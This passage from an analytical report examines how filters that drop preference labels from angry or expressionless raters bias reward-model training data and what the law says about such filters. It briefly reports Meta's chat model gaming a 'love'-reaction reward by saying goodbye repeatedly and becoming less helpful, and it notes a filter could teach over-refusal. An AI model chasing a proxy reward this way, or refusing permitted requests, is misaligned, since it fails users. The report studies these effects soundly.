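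The greater danger is that people who disclose differ from those who don't. If the filter discards 25% of the labels of those who disclose and 55% of those who don't, the true average is still 40%, but the audit reports 25%. The audit could also report too high a rate. Someone who masks well may avoid both flags and questions about a diagnosis, in which case the filter would discard a larger share of labels from raters who disclose. A developer can't tell from the survey alone whether the reported rate is too low or too high.

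Some raters can't disclose an illness because they don't yet know they have it, as in early Parkinson's disease. Checking for individuals with too many flags, whatever their group, covers these raters too. Suppose 1,000 raters each label 50 dull, harmless pairs over several days, and the detector flags 10% of the labels. If those flags fell at random, each rater would get about five, and the chance that any given rater got 15 or more would be under 1 in 10,000. If 20 raters do, the detector is very probably misreading something persistent, such as a still face, an unusual voice or a badly placed lamp. The developer can then talk to those 20 people and, with their consent, review their recordings, without asking anyone for a diagnosis.

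## Measuring what the lost labels do to the preference data and the trained model

Discarding more labels from some groups than from others biases the trained model only if the groups' preferences differ or the filter removes labels that express a particular opinion. The retention ratio measures neither, so a developer has to check which answers the discarded labels favoured.

### When a smaller share changes the result

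In the SpanEmo example, filtering reduced AAVE labels from 12% to 6.9% of the dataset. Suppose that 70% of the AAVE labels and 45% of the others favour answer A over answer B. The overall share that favours A is then

- before filtering: (0.12 × 0.70) + (0.88 × 0.45) = 48%
- after filtering: (0.069 × 0.70) + (0.931 × 0.45) = 46.7%

The filter discarded 62% of the AAVE labels but moved the overall preference rate by only 1.3 percentage points. This shift equals the change in the group's share of the labels (5.1 points) multiplied by the gap between the groups' preference rates (0.25). A small group has little influence on the overall rate even before filtering, so removing most of its labels changes that rate only slightly.

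When the affected group is larger, filtering can reverse the majority preference. Suppose the group supplies half the labels and prefers A 80% of the time, while everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. With the same retention ratio of 0.55, the group's share of the labels falls from 50% to 35.5%. Support for A drops from 55% to 47.7%, so the majority now favours B. A vendor that hires half its raters in one country could see this reversal on a question where those raters disagree with the rest.

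### How far groups differ in real datasets

The gap between groups depends heavily on what people are judging. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries rated 21 language models in live conversations, many of them about values or controversial subjects. The models' ranking changed with the participants' region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa.

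In a newer and larger dataset, model rankings varied more with age than with ethnicity. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in the US and UK for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

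The result for age matters for a flatness filter because Parkinson's disease, which often reduces facial expression, is much more common in older people. Such a filter could therefore remove labels from the age group whose preferences a younger workforce represents worst.

Rank differences are hard to convert into percentages. When models are nearly tied, a tiny change in preference can move one of them several places, and Petrova and colleagues could not statistically separate many of the lower-ranked models. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from samples of 100 people were noisy, so some of the regional shifts may be due to chance.

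The figures are clearer for judgements of safety. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had a diverse group of US raters judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Seventy per cent of the Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters.

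That conversation is not typical. When Homan and colleagues analysed it together with a larger set of conversations from the same project, race alone had no clear effect on safety ratings, but combinations of traits did. For example, they estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. Estimates for such narrow groups are uncertain because there were only 252 raters in total.

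Other evidence suggests that demographics explain little of why raters disagree. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual raters' answers on five tasks, including the DICES safety ratings. Telling the model a rater's age, gender, race and education barely improved its predictions for people it had not seen in training. For raters it had seen, the rater's ID number helped much more than those four traits. None of the tasks involved choosing between two answers, but the result is a reason not to treat any one rater as representative of a group.

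A trait can explain little of the variation and still go with a large gap. For a choice between two answers, the share of the variation that group membership explains is

q(1 − q)(a − b)² / p(1 − p),

where q is the group's share of the labels, a and b are the rates at which the group and everyone else prefer A, and p is the overall rate. In the AAVE example, the 25-point gap explains only 2.6% of the variation, partly because the group is small.

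For comparison, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views in a US survey explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. If the respondents had formed two equal groups and their answers had split evenly overall, those percentages would correspond to gaps of about 32 and 12 percentage points between the two groups.

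The same paper shows why a developer should not estimate these gaps by having a language model simulate the raters. In the models' answers, political views appeared to explain 60% to 69% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles.

If a filter discards labels regardless of the opinions they express, it will probably do little harm on most prompts and much more on a few, such as those that touch on a group's history or values. An average over the whole dataset would hide this, so developers should look separately at the prompts where the groups disagree most.

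### From a shifted percentage to a changed model

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of ln(48/52), or −0.08, for 48% support for A, and −0.13 for 46.7% support. The filter therefore lowers A's score relative to B's by about 0.05. In the example where the group supplies half the labels, the gap falls by 0.29, from 0.20 to −0.09.

Training the chat model on these scores can enlarge the difference, especially if the penalty for departing from its starting behaviour is weak. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a formula for the effect of strained raters that applies equally to missing ones. If the score gap shifts by Δ and the penalty has strength λ, the odds that an ideally trained model gives A rather than B change by a factor of

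e^(Δ/λ).

With λ = 0.1, a shift of −0.05 multiplies the odds by about 0.6. The table shows how often the model would give answer A in the two examples, assuming that A and B are the only possible answers and the starting model gives them equally often.

| Penalty λ | Group supplies 12%: before filter | After filter | Group supplies 50%: before filter | After filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 47% | 55% | 48% |
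| 0.1 | 31% | 21% | 88% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 7% | 98% | 14% |

When the penalty weight λ is 1, the model gives each answer about as often as raters preferred it. A weaker penalty makes the model exaggerate the majority's preference, even if nobody has filtered the labels. A filter does the most damage when it changes which answer has the majority, because training then exaggerates what was originally the minority's preference.

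These values of λ are illustrative, and real training does not reach the ideal result exactly. A reward model also learns from many pairs at once, so if a filter shifts the gap in the same direction on many similar prompts, the model may learn a general rule, such as that blunt answers are worse. Shifts in different directions are more likely to cancel out.

This kind of exaggeration appeared in a real product when Meta trained a chat model to earn "love" reactions, using a reward model trained on those reactions. In the reward model's training data, messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as the average message to receive a love reaction. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 0.72% of the chat model's replies contained "bye" before this training. The share rose to 2.0% when the reward model's score had a small weight in training and 2.8% when it had a larger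 one. With the larger weight, the chat model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished the conversation.

### When the discarded labels share an opinion

The calculations so far assume that within each group, the filter discards labels for A and for B equally often. An anger filter probably would not, because a rater's anger is often a complaint about one of the answers, as with the remark about accents. Discarding the label then makes that answer look better than it is.

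Suppose the filter keeps a share s of the labels that favour A and a share t of those that favour B. The score gap then shifts by

ln(s/t),

regardless of how many raters preferred A. For example, 60% of raters might choose A because B is condescending. Some of them are visibly annoyed, so the filter keeps only 70% of their labels, compared with 90% of the labels for B. Support for A falls to 54%, and the score gap shifts by ln(0.7/0.9), or −0.25.

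That is about five times the shift in the AAVE example, even though this filter discards only 22% of all labels, compared with 34% for the SpanEmo filter. The loss could also fall equally on every group, in which case the retention ratio in an audit would be a perfect 1.

Both problems can occur together. In the AAVE example, suppose the filter still keeps 38% of the group's labels, but 30% of those for A and 57% of those for B. Only 55% of the group's remaining labels then favour A, instead of 70%, and overall support for A falls to 45.7%. Giving the remaining labels extra weight would restore the group's share of the dataset, but the group would still appear to prefer A much less than it does.

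The conversation about the lynching tree shows the difference with real labels. Of 104 raters, 61 (59%) called it unsafe. If a filter discarded Black raters' labels at SpanEmo's AAVE rate and everyone else's at its GAE rate, regardless of their answers, it would remove about 39 labels and the share of unsafe labels would fall to 57%. If it discarded only the labels of the 16 Black raters who called the conversation unsafe, the share would fall to 51%. Nobody recorded whether those raters were angry, but anger would be an understandable reaction.

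Meta's experience with love reactions is better evidence that emotional feedback depends on what an answer contains. The reactions clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where users bonded with the chatbot. Users rarely gave hearts even to appropriate refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalised them. Removing unsafe examples from the reward model's training data barely helped, and Meta relied on a separate safety score to counteract the problem.

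Rewarding affection also made the chat model less helpful, even though its training still rewarded helpfulness and safety. With the larger weight on love, users gave 28% more hearts, but the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%. With the smaller weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by 4%. At either weight, the chat model also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

An anger filter also selects feedback by emotion, but it might cause the opposite error with refusals. It would discard labels from users who are angry about an unnecessary refusal and keep labels from those who did not mind it, so the model could learn to refuse too often. Meta's study did not test this, and users' love reactions are very different from paid raters' comparisons.

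### What other filters have removed

The closest evidence on how filtering changes a set of opinions comes from tests of filters that detect careless raters. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such filters on the DICES safety ratings and on a survey of crowdworkers' opinions about their work. Both datasets list the people whom the original researchers judged to be spammers, meaning people who answered without genuine effort. The lists include 19 of the 123 DICES raters and 40 of the 207 survey workers.

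Fleisig and colleagues ranked raters with three filters, removed more and more of the lowest-ranked, and compared the results with removing raters at random. MACE estimates how likely each rater is to give the correct answer rather than spam. CrowdTruth scores raters by how well they agree with others, with some allowance for ambiguous items. The simplest filter uses Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two people.

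The filters often removed genuine raters who disagreed with the majority. On the survey, no filter classified workers more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer, which was right for 81% of them. On DICES, MACE and Cohen's kappa beat that assumption only while removing fewer than 10% of raters. Once a filter had removed more than about 5% of raters, the average label moved further from the genuine raters' average.

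The filters failed partly because they targeted the wrong behaviour. Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who clicks "No" every time can agree with the majority more often than a thoughtful dissenter does. An anger filter would probably miss these spammers too, since people who repeat one answer have no particular reason to look angry.

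Removing fewer than 5% of raters is a sensible default for filters of this kind, but it does not guarantee that an affect filter would be safe. The 5% figure comes from only two datasets, and an affect filter that removed few raters could do harm if they all held the same view. The figure still suggests that a filter needs strong evidence in its favour if it discards 14% to 62% of a group's labels, as in the worked examples with the two text detectors.

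Manual checks can also remove groups unequally. Aroyo and colleagues excluded the 19 DICES raters for signs such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating. Comparing the raters they recruited with those they kept shows whom they lost:

| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
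| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |

The retention ratio for men compared with women was 0.84. Black and White raters differed much less, with a ratio of 0.95. The table shows that a filter with no emotion detector can produce unequal losses, so this filter is a useful baseline for judging an affect filter. The table does not show that the filter was biased, because the numbers are small and the men may have been more careless.

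Petrova and colleagues used a language model to detect one-word replies, repeated messages and signs of disengagement, and to give participants feedback while they could still improve. They removed only participants who received three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of the sample.

Ghafouri and colleagues found a much larger effect. Removing raters who judged similar prompts inconsistently flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. Their data came from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which US raters scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest.

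Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that ordinary datasets record noise as values. Some of the inconsistencies do look like noise. One rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and zero to a reworded version. In PRISM, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A developer would probably lose no preferences by discarding such scores.

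The other interpretation is that the filter removed an opinion. Random errors would not make one set of raters 13 points more lenient on average, and removing lenient raters makes more prompts look harmful. *PluriHarms* concludes that judgements of harm depend on the rater as well as the prompt. Part of the pattern may also come from the scale. Someone who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 cannot be very inconsistent, so a consistency test favours people who find most things harmful.

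The two interpretations predict different scores for harmless prompts. If inconsistent raters were mostly answering at random, their average scores should be closer to the middle of the scale, so they should rate harmless prompts as more harmful than consistent raters do. If they are more permissive, they should rate these prompts as equally or less harmful. Retesting them would also help, because a person who is lenient both times holds an opinion, even if the exact scores vary.

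Both explanations are probably partly right. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model. The 18.6% therefore shows how much a filter can change a dataset's verdicts, but not whether the new verdicts are more accurate. A developer who saw an affect filter flip many majorities couldn't tell from that alone whether the data had improved.

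People who build datasets have noticed similar problems. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 of them for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*. One said that quality filters removed African American and Hispanic vernacular because it was not "perfect English". Another said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks. These are personal accounts rather than measurements, but they describe filters already in use.

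### Which kind of pluralism suffers

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes distributional, Overton and steerable versions of it. Losing the same labels affects each version differently.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would. The shift from 48% to 46.7% directly measures the harm to this goal. However, the table of penalties shows that ordinary training can miss the goal by much more, even with perfect data. A developer who wants proportional answers would have to change the training method as well as the filter.

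A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers to a question. This requires every view to appear in the data, but not in exact proportion. Suppose each pair receives five labels from randomly chosen raters. A group that supplies 12% of labels has at least one label on 47% of pairs. If its share falls to 6.9% and the developer replaces the discarded labels, the figure drops to 30%. A view that only this group holds could easily disappear from the data on many subjects.

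A steerably pluralistic model can adopt a particular group's perspective when asked. To train it to do so, the number of labels from the group matters more than the group's share of the total. If the filter keeps 38% of the group's labels at random, estimates of the group's preferences become about 1.6 times as uncertain, and collecting more labels solves the problem. If the filter mostly removes complaints, the model learns a milder version of the group's views. Collecting more labels with the same filter would not correct this error and would make the developer more confident in the wrong estimate.

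The average can even improve while a minority loses out. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting samples of 100 US participants choose one model for everybody. All-White samples tended to choose models that suited the population as a whole better than those chosen by representative samples, but suited non-White people worse. Whichever model a sample chose, most people would have preferred something else, because even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer.

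Ghafouri and colleagues object that pluralism only makes sense for preferences that people really hold. Preserving a group's random answers does not help the group. This is a good reason to check label quality, but it does not support removing more labels from one group, since demographic traits barely predicted inconsistency in their data.

### Separating the causes by training four reward models

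A developer can measure these effects by training four reward models that differ only in which labels they use:

- Model 1 uses all the labels.
- Model 2 uses a random selection, equal in number to the labels that survive the affect filter.
- Model 3 also uses a random selection of that size, but each group has the same share as it does after the affect filter.
- Model 4 uses the labels that actually survive the affect filter.

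The difference between Models 1 and 2 shows the effect of having less data. The difference between Models 2 and 3 shows the effect of changing each group's share of the data. Any difference between Models 3 and 4 comes from which labels, including any complaints, the filter removed within each group.

The developer should test all four models on unfiltered labels and report the results separately for each group. A test set filtered for affect would be missing the same complaints as the training data, so Model 4 could score well without accounting for them. The developer should also repeat the random selections several times, since chance could produce small differences between models.

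Outside researchers could try a version of this now with PRISM, a public dataset that links each participant's ratings to their background and to their written comment on each conversation. They could run a text detector on the comments, which average 29 words, drop the ratings that came with angry ones, and see which participants and opinions disappeared. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and some groups would be too small to compare. But this would be the first direct measurement of how an affect filter changes real preference data, and it would not require recording anyone's face or voice.

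## Choosing an alternative to discarding labels, within the law

Instead of discarding labels, developers who worry about raters' moods can improve working conditions, ask the same question again on another day, or give doubtful labels less weight. No developer is known to run an affect filter, so comparing these options with one means relying on related experiments and arithmetic. The law also rules out some options. In the European Union, a company generally may not use software to read paid raters' emotions from their faces or voices, whatever it then does with the labels.

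### Reducing the strain

Better working conditions deal with the problem before it reaches the data, without a detector that could misread raters. If raters carry distress over from moderating violent material, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect, a vendor can schedule that work and the preference comparisons on different days. If the comparisons themselves are upsetting, the vendor can limit how many distressing prompts a rater sees in a shift.

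Working conditions may have a lot of room for improvement. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a report in which 94% of crowdworkers had done work that was rejected or unpaid. Workers often can't tell beforehand that a task contains disturbing material, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from talking about it, even to get support. This research is several years old and covers crowdwork platforms, so conditions may differ at the vendors that supply preference labels.

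The main drawbacks are expense and slower delivery. Letting raters opt out of distressing prompts can also exclude some raters' opinions. Díaz and colleagues note that among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely to identify it as abuse. If women skip prompts about harassment more often than men, more of the remaining labels will come from people who are less likely to recognise it. A vendor should still let people opt out, but it may have to recruit replacements with similar experience.

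A vendor could test this remedy by giving a random half of its raters a lighter schedule and having both halves compare the same neutral pairs. If the two halves make nearly the same choices, this kind of strain has little effect that a filter could correct.

### Asking the rater

Repeating a comparison on another day tests the label itself rather than the rater's expression. Suppose a developer uses SpanEmo, as in the worked example, but repeats the flagged comparisons and drops a label only if the rater's answer changes. If 20% of answers change in both groups, the developer loses 12.4% of the AAVE labels and 6.1% of the GAE labels. The retention ratio is 0.93, compared with 0.55 when every flagged label is discarded. Choosing the repeated comparisons at random would remove the detector's influence.

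Dropping every changed answer is still too harsh. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They classified 25 as having no real preference behind them, such as scores for a routine greeting. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One participant gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second, both of which are reasonable reactions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that a developer can defensibly train on it. So when two answers conflict, the developer could count each as half a label.

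Repeating every comparison would double the cost of labeling. Repeating a small subset may be enough to tell whether flagged labels are less stable than others, though nobody knows how small it can be. Repetition also can't detect strain that lasts for months.

Voluntary self-report is cheaper and avoids the detector's errors, but raters with alexithymia may not know what to report, and raters who are paid per label have little reason to admit to a bad mood if the label may then be discarded. A button that lets raters postpone a pair, without giving a reason or losing pay, would avoid both problems for those who notice that they need a break. The developer should check whether some groups postpone certain subjects and never return to them.

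### Changing what a flag does

The table applies several treatments to the SpanEmo example, in which AAVE comments accompany 12% of the labels before filtering.

| Treatment | AAVE share afterwards | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Discard flagged labels | 6.9% | Only the detector |
| Count each flagged label as half | 10.0% | Only the detector |
| Repeat flagged comparisons and drop changed answers | 11.3% | More of the raters' time |
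| Raise the threshold for AAVE | 12.5% | A dialect score for every comment |
| Discard the same percentage of each dialect's labels, up to a cap | 12.0% | A dialect score for every comment |
| Discard flagged labels, then reweight by dialect | 12.0% | A dialect score for every comment |
| Keep every label with its emotion score | 12.0% | Secure storage for sensitive data |

Down-weighting flagged labels instead of discarding them reduces the benefit of filtering about as much as the harm. Counting flagged labels as half causes about two fifths of the loss in AAVE's share that discarding them would. In the strain example, where the detector flagged 70% of strained labels and 20% of others, half weights reduce the 3-point shift to 2.3 points and discarding reduces it to 1.3, so half weights also provide about two fifths of the benefit. Half weights are therefore a reasonable hedge for a developer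 who is unsure about the detector, though they don't make the detector any fairer.

Comparing each rater's scores with that rater's own baseline corrects for a face or voice that the detector always misreads. Suppose one calm rater's anger scores average 0.6 and another's average 0.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single threshold of 0.7 flags the first rater about 16% of the time and the second almost never. A threshold two standard deviations above each rater's own average flags both about 2% of the time. This might help someone like Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente. According to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), she has struggled with software that scores her empathy, because her voice is hoarse.

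If a rater's baseline is recorded during months of strain, the filter would treat the strain as normal and miss the condition that best justifies filtering. A baseline also can't add information that the signal lacks. If a rater's face barely moves, the detector will flag its largest movements, which may have nothing to do with emotion.

Separate thresholds can equalise false positive rates between groups, but the detector then misses more anger in one of them. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering SpanEmo's false positive rate for AAVE from 60% to 25% means raising the threshold by 0.93 standard deviations, which reduces its sensitivity to anger in AAVE from 80% to about 47%. Thresholds based on race or nationality would also treat individuals according to a group average and could be unlawful. Basing them on the dialect of the comment is more accurate and somewhat safer.

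A cap on removals limits the damage from a bad detector, and tests of filters for careless raters suggest keeping removals below about 5% of labels. The cap should apply within each group. With 10,000 labels, an overall cap of 5% allows 500 removals, and if all 500 came from a group that supplied 1,200 labels, that group would lose 42% of its feedback. A cap also limits what a good detector can achieve. In the strain example, a detector that removed only strained labels would reduce the shift from 3 points to only 2.4 under the cap.

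### Why reweighting restores numbers but not opinions

After filtering, a developer can give the surviving labels from a depleted group enough extra weight to restore the group's original share. This works if the filter removed labels regardless of the answers they favoured, but not if it mostly removed complaints.

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers, and answer A insults a group that 20 of them belong to. Sixteen of the 20 choose answer B, and the filter discards 12 of those labels because the raters are visibly angry. The developer then counts each of the group's eight remaining labels as 2.5 labels.

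| | Group: A | Group: B | Others: A | Others: B | Overall support for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 4 | 16 | 44 | 36 | 48% |
| After filtering | 4 | 4 | 44 | 36 | 54.5% |
| After reweighting | 10 | 10 | 44 | 36 | 54% |

The group again supplies a fifth of the labels, but it now appears evenly split, and the insulting answer still wins. The estimate also remains as imprecise as one based on eight people. The developer could find weights that restore the original 16 to 4 split only by knowing how the discarded raters had voted, and in that case it could keep their labels.

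### Keeping every label with its score

Attaching the emotion score to each label lets the developer postpone deciding which labels to discard. The developer can train with and without the flagged labels, try other thresholds, and reverse a mistake, none of which is possible after deletion.

The emotion score could also be an input to the reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let each answer's score in the Bradley–Terry formula depend on the rater's state, so the same answer can score differently for a calm rater and a strained one. Current reward models average over the states in the data. A developer with emotion scores could instead try to estimate how raters would have chosen in an ordinary state, and train the chat model on those estimates.

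This would correct for anger about an unpaid invoice. But if raters are angry because an answer insults them, the "ordinary" prediction will mostly reflect people who didn't notice the insult, and the complaint disappears just as it would under a filter. Keeping scores also creates a record of each rater's apparent emotions, which an employer could later use for other purposes.

### What to show before discarding a label

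The default should be to keep the label, because deletion is hard to correct and the benefit is unproven. A developer should discard flagged labels only after showing all of the following with its own raters:

1. **Flagged labels are worse.** When raters repeat comparisons, they change their answers to flagged pairs clearly more often than their answers to similar unflagged pairs. Detecting a difference between 15% and 25% takes about 250 independent labels of each kind.
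2. **The answers did not cause the emotion.** The signs of it appeared before the rater saw the responses, or the rater confirms another cause.
3. **Calm raters in every group keep their labels about equally often.** A dry run should establish this and should count labels that the detector could not score.
4. **The filter improves the reward model for each group.** The test should use unfiltered labels and compare the filter with random removal of the same number.
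5. **Nothing gentler works as well.** The comparison should at least include repeating the question and improving working conditions.

If the first test fails, the developer has no reason to filter. If only the third or fourth fails, that might justify further work on the detector, but not deleting labels in the meantime.

Raters should also be able to see and challenge a flag, without losing pay while they do so. Pannini and Benassi (2026) report in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* that workers in UK call centres fear that sentiment scores penalise their tone or accent. Workers felt less negative about the tools where they could challenge a score and managers could correct it.

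### The EU ban on inferring workers' emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits companies from selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the European Commission interprets this ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

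An affect filter that reads paid raters' faces or voices almost certainly breaks this rule. The Commission's examples of prohibited practices include a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The ban covers virtual workplaces and protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and the self-employed as well as employees. It also protects job candidates, so a vendor couldn't use the filter in its entrance test. Storing the scores or giving flagged labels half weight would not avoid the ban, because it applies to the inference itself.

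A filter that scores only the words in a rater's comment is probably outside the ban, because the Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This covers faces, voices, heartbeats, brain signals and the way a person types, but not the content of written text. Adding typing rhythm to the score would therefore bring the filter inside the ban.

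Relying heavily on this distinction is risky for developers. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes the limit from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system, and its example of permitted text analysis concerns an article's tone, not a worker's mood. A court could read the ban more broadly or more narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that EU data protection law counts data as biometric only if they can uniquely identify a person, and that under the AI Act the term should be interpreted in the light of that law. On that reading, some face and voice detectors would escape the ban.

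Whether a filter is lawful also depends on what its maker claims it detects. The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so software that detects tired faces may be lawful. But the Commission regards inferring students' interest and attention as prohibited, and the same reasoning should apply to bored raters. The same flatness filter could therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on whether its maker says a blank face means tiredness or boredom.

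The medical and safety exception is narrow. It does not allow general stress monitoring or burnout detection, which are close to what a developer concerned about sustained strain would want. Even where an employer may lawfully monitor emotions for safety, it may not use the data for anything else, including filtering labels.

### Users, and raters outside the EU

Ordinary chatbot users are not at work, so the ban does not protect them. The Commission says a call centre may track its customers' anger, and by the same reasoning a company could analyse the voices of people who use its chatbot at home. It is less clear whether the ban protects people who talk to a chatbot as part of their job, because the guidelines define the workplace by the tasks people do there rather than by who supplies the software.

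Emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools counts as high-risk, so those who make and use it will have extra duties. An amendment passed this year postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Article 50 already requires companies to tell people when they are exposed to such a system.

Data protection law also applies, whether or not the data are biometric. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and still found that the bank had broken several rules.

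The Act can also apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. The Act would probably cover a developer in Paris that received emotion scores from a vendor in Nairobi. It is much less clear whether it applies if a US developer filters labels in Kenya and later sells the finished chatbot in Europe, because Europeans use the chatbot's output, not the emotion detector's.

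The UK has no equivalent ban and, as Pannini and Benassi describe, relies on sector regulators to apply general principles. California has gone further than the UK, and Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883, which restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions, on 30 September 2026. Under the state's usual rule, it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

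The California law may cover text. Santiago's *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (2026) reports that the definition of surveillance tools includes those that collect employees' communications, and that penalties are up to $500 per violation. However, the Associated Press's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the ban as applying to predictions from biometric data. Contractors may have less protection in California than in the EU. An earlier version of the bill expressly included independent contractors, according to the California Assembly's summary, but Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance* describes the version that passed as protecting an "employee's" emotional state.

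### Enforcement in 2026

The EU ban has applied since February 2025, and the Act's rules on penalties since August 2025. A company that uses a prohibited system can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission announced that enforcement of the Act's prohibitions would begin on 2 August 2026, with national authorities sharing the work.

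Denmark's digital government agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, supervises this ban and several others, as its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* sets out. In September 2026 it announced that it had completed its first inspections of prohibited practices, in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). The announcement is not evidence that anyone has been fined for reading workers' emotions. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) explains that a separate new prohibition, which took effect on 2 December, concerns AI-generated sexual images made without consent.

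### Discrimination law

A text filter that falls outside the EU ban may still discriminate. Under EU, UK and US law, a rule that looks neutral can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. EU and UK lawyers call this indirect discrimination, and US lawyers call it disparate impact.

EU directives prohibit indirect discrimination at work on grounds that include ethnic origin and disability. An employer can defend a filter that disadvantages one of these groups by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Better training data might well be a legitimate aim, but discarding labels is hard to call necessary if asking for them again works as well. Employers must also make reasonable accommodation for disabled people, for instance by exempting a rater with facial palsy from a face filter. The directives don't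 cover differences based on nationality alone, so a filter that removes more labels from one country's raters is not automatically discriminatory.

Self-employed raters have fairly good protection in the EU. In *J.K. v TP* (2023), the Court of Justice applied the Employment Equality Directive to a freelance video editor whose client had stopped giving him work.

In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination and also prohibits treating disabled people unfavourably, without justification, "because of something arising" from their disability. A rater with Parkinson's disease who lost work because of a still face could use the second rule without statistics about other raters, if the employer knew or should have known of the disability. The Act covers people with a contract to do work personally, but the Supreme Court held in *Jivraj v Hashwani* (2011) that this excludes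 independent providers who are not in a subordinate position. A closely supervised rater therefore has a stronger claim than a freelancer who picks tasks from a platform.

US protection is weaker for the people who do much of this work. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment practices with an unjustified disparate impact by race, sex, religion or national origin, and the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts selection criteria that screen out disabled people. Both generally protect employees and applicants but not independent contractors, and Díaz and colleagues describe US crowdworkers as independent contractors. Section 1981, a law from 1866, protects contractors from racial discrimination, but only if it is intentional, and bias in a detector is usually unintentional.

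Enforcement has also weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue. Separate thresholds are also risky, because Title VII forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on hiring and promotion tests. That rule could cover a filter used to decide which raters to hire, but probably not one that only selects labels.

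Whether discarding a label counts as treating the rater badly is uncertain in all three places. If raters receive full pay and never learn that the developer dropped their labels, a court may find that they suffered no disadvantage, even if their group's views vanish from the dataset. A claim is much stronger if flags reduce someone's pay or access to future work. Disability may come up often in such claims, since Díaz and colleagues note that many people do crowdwork because health problems prevent them from working outside the home.
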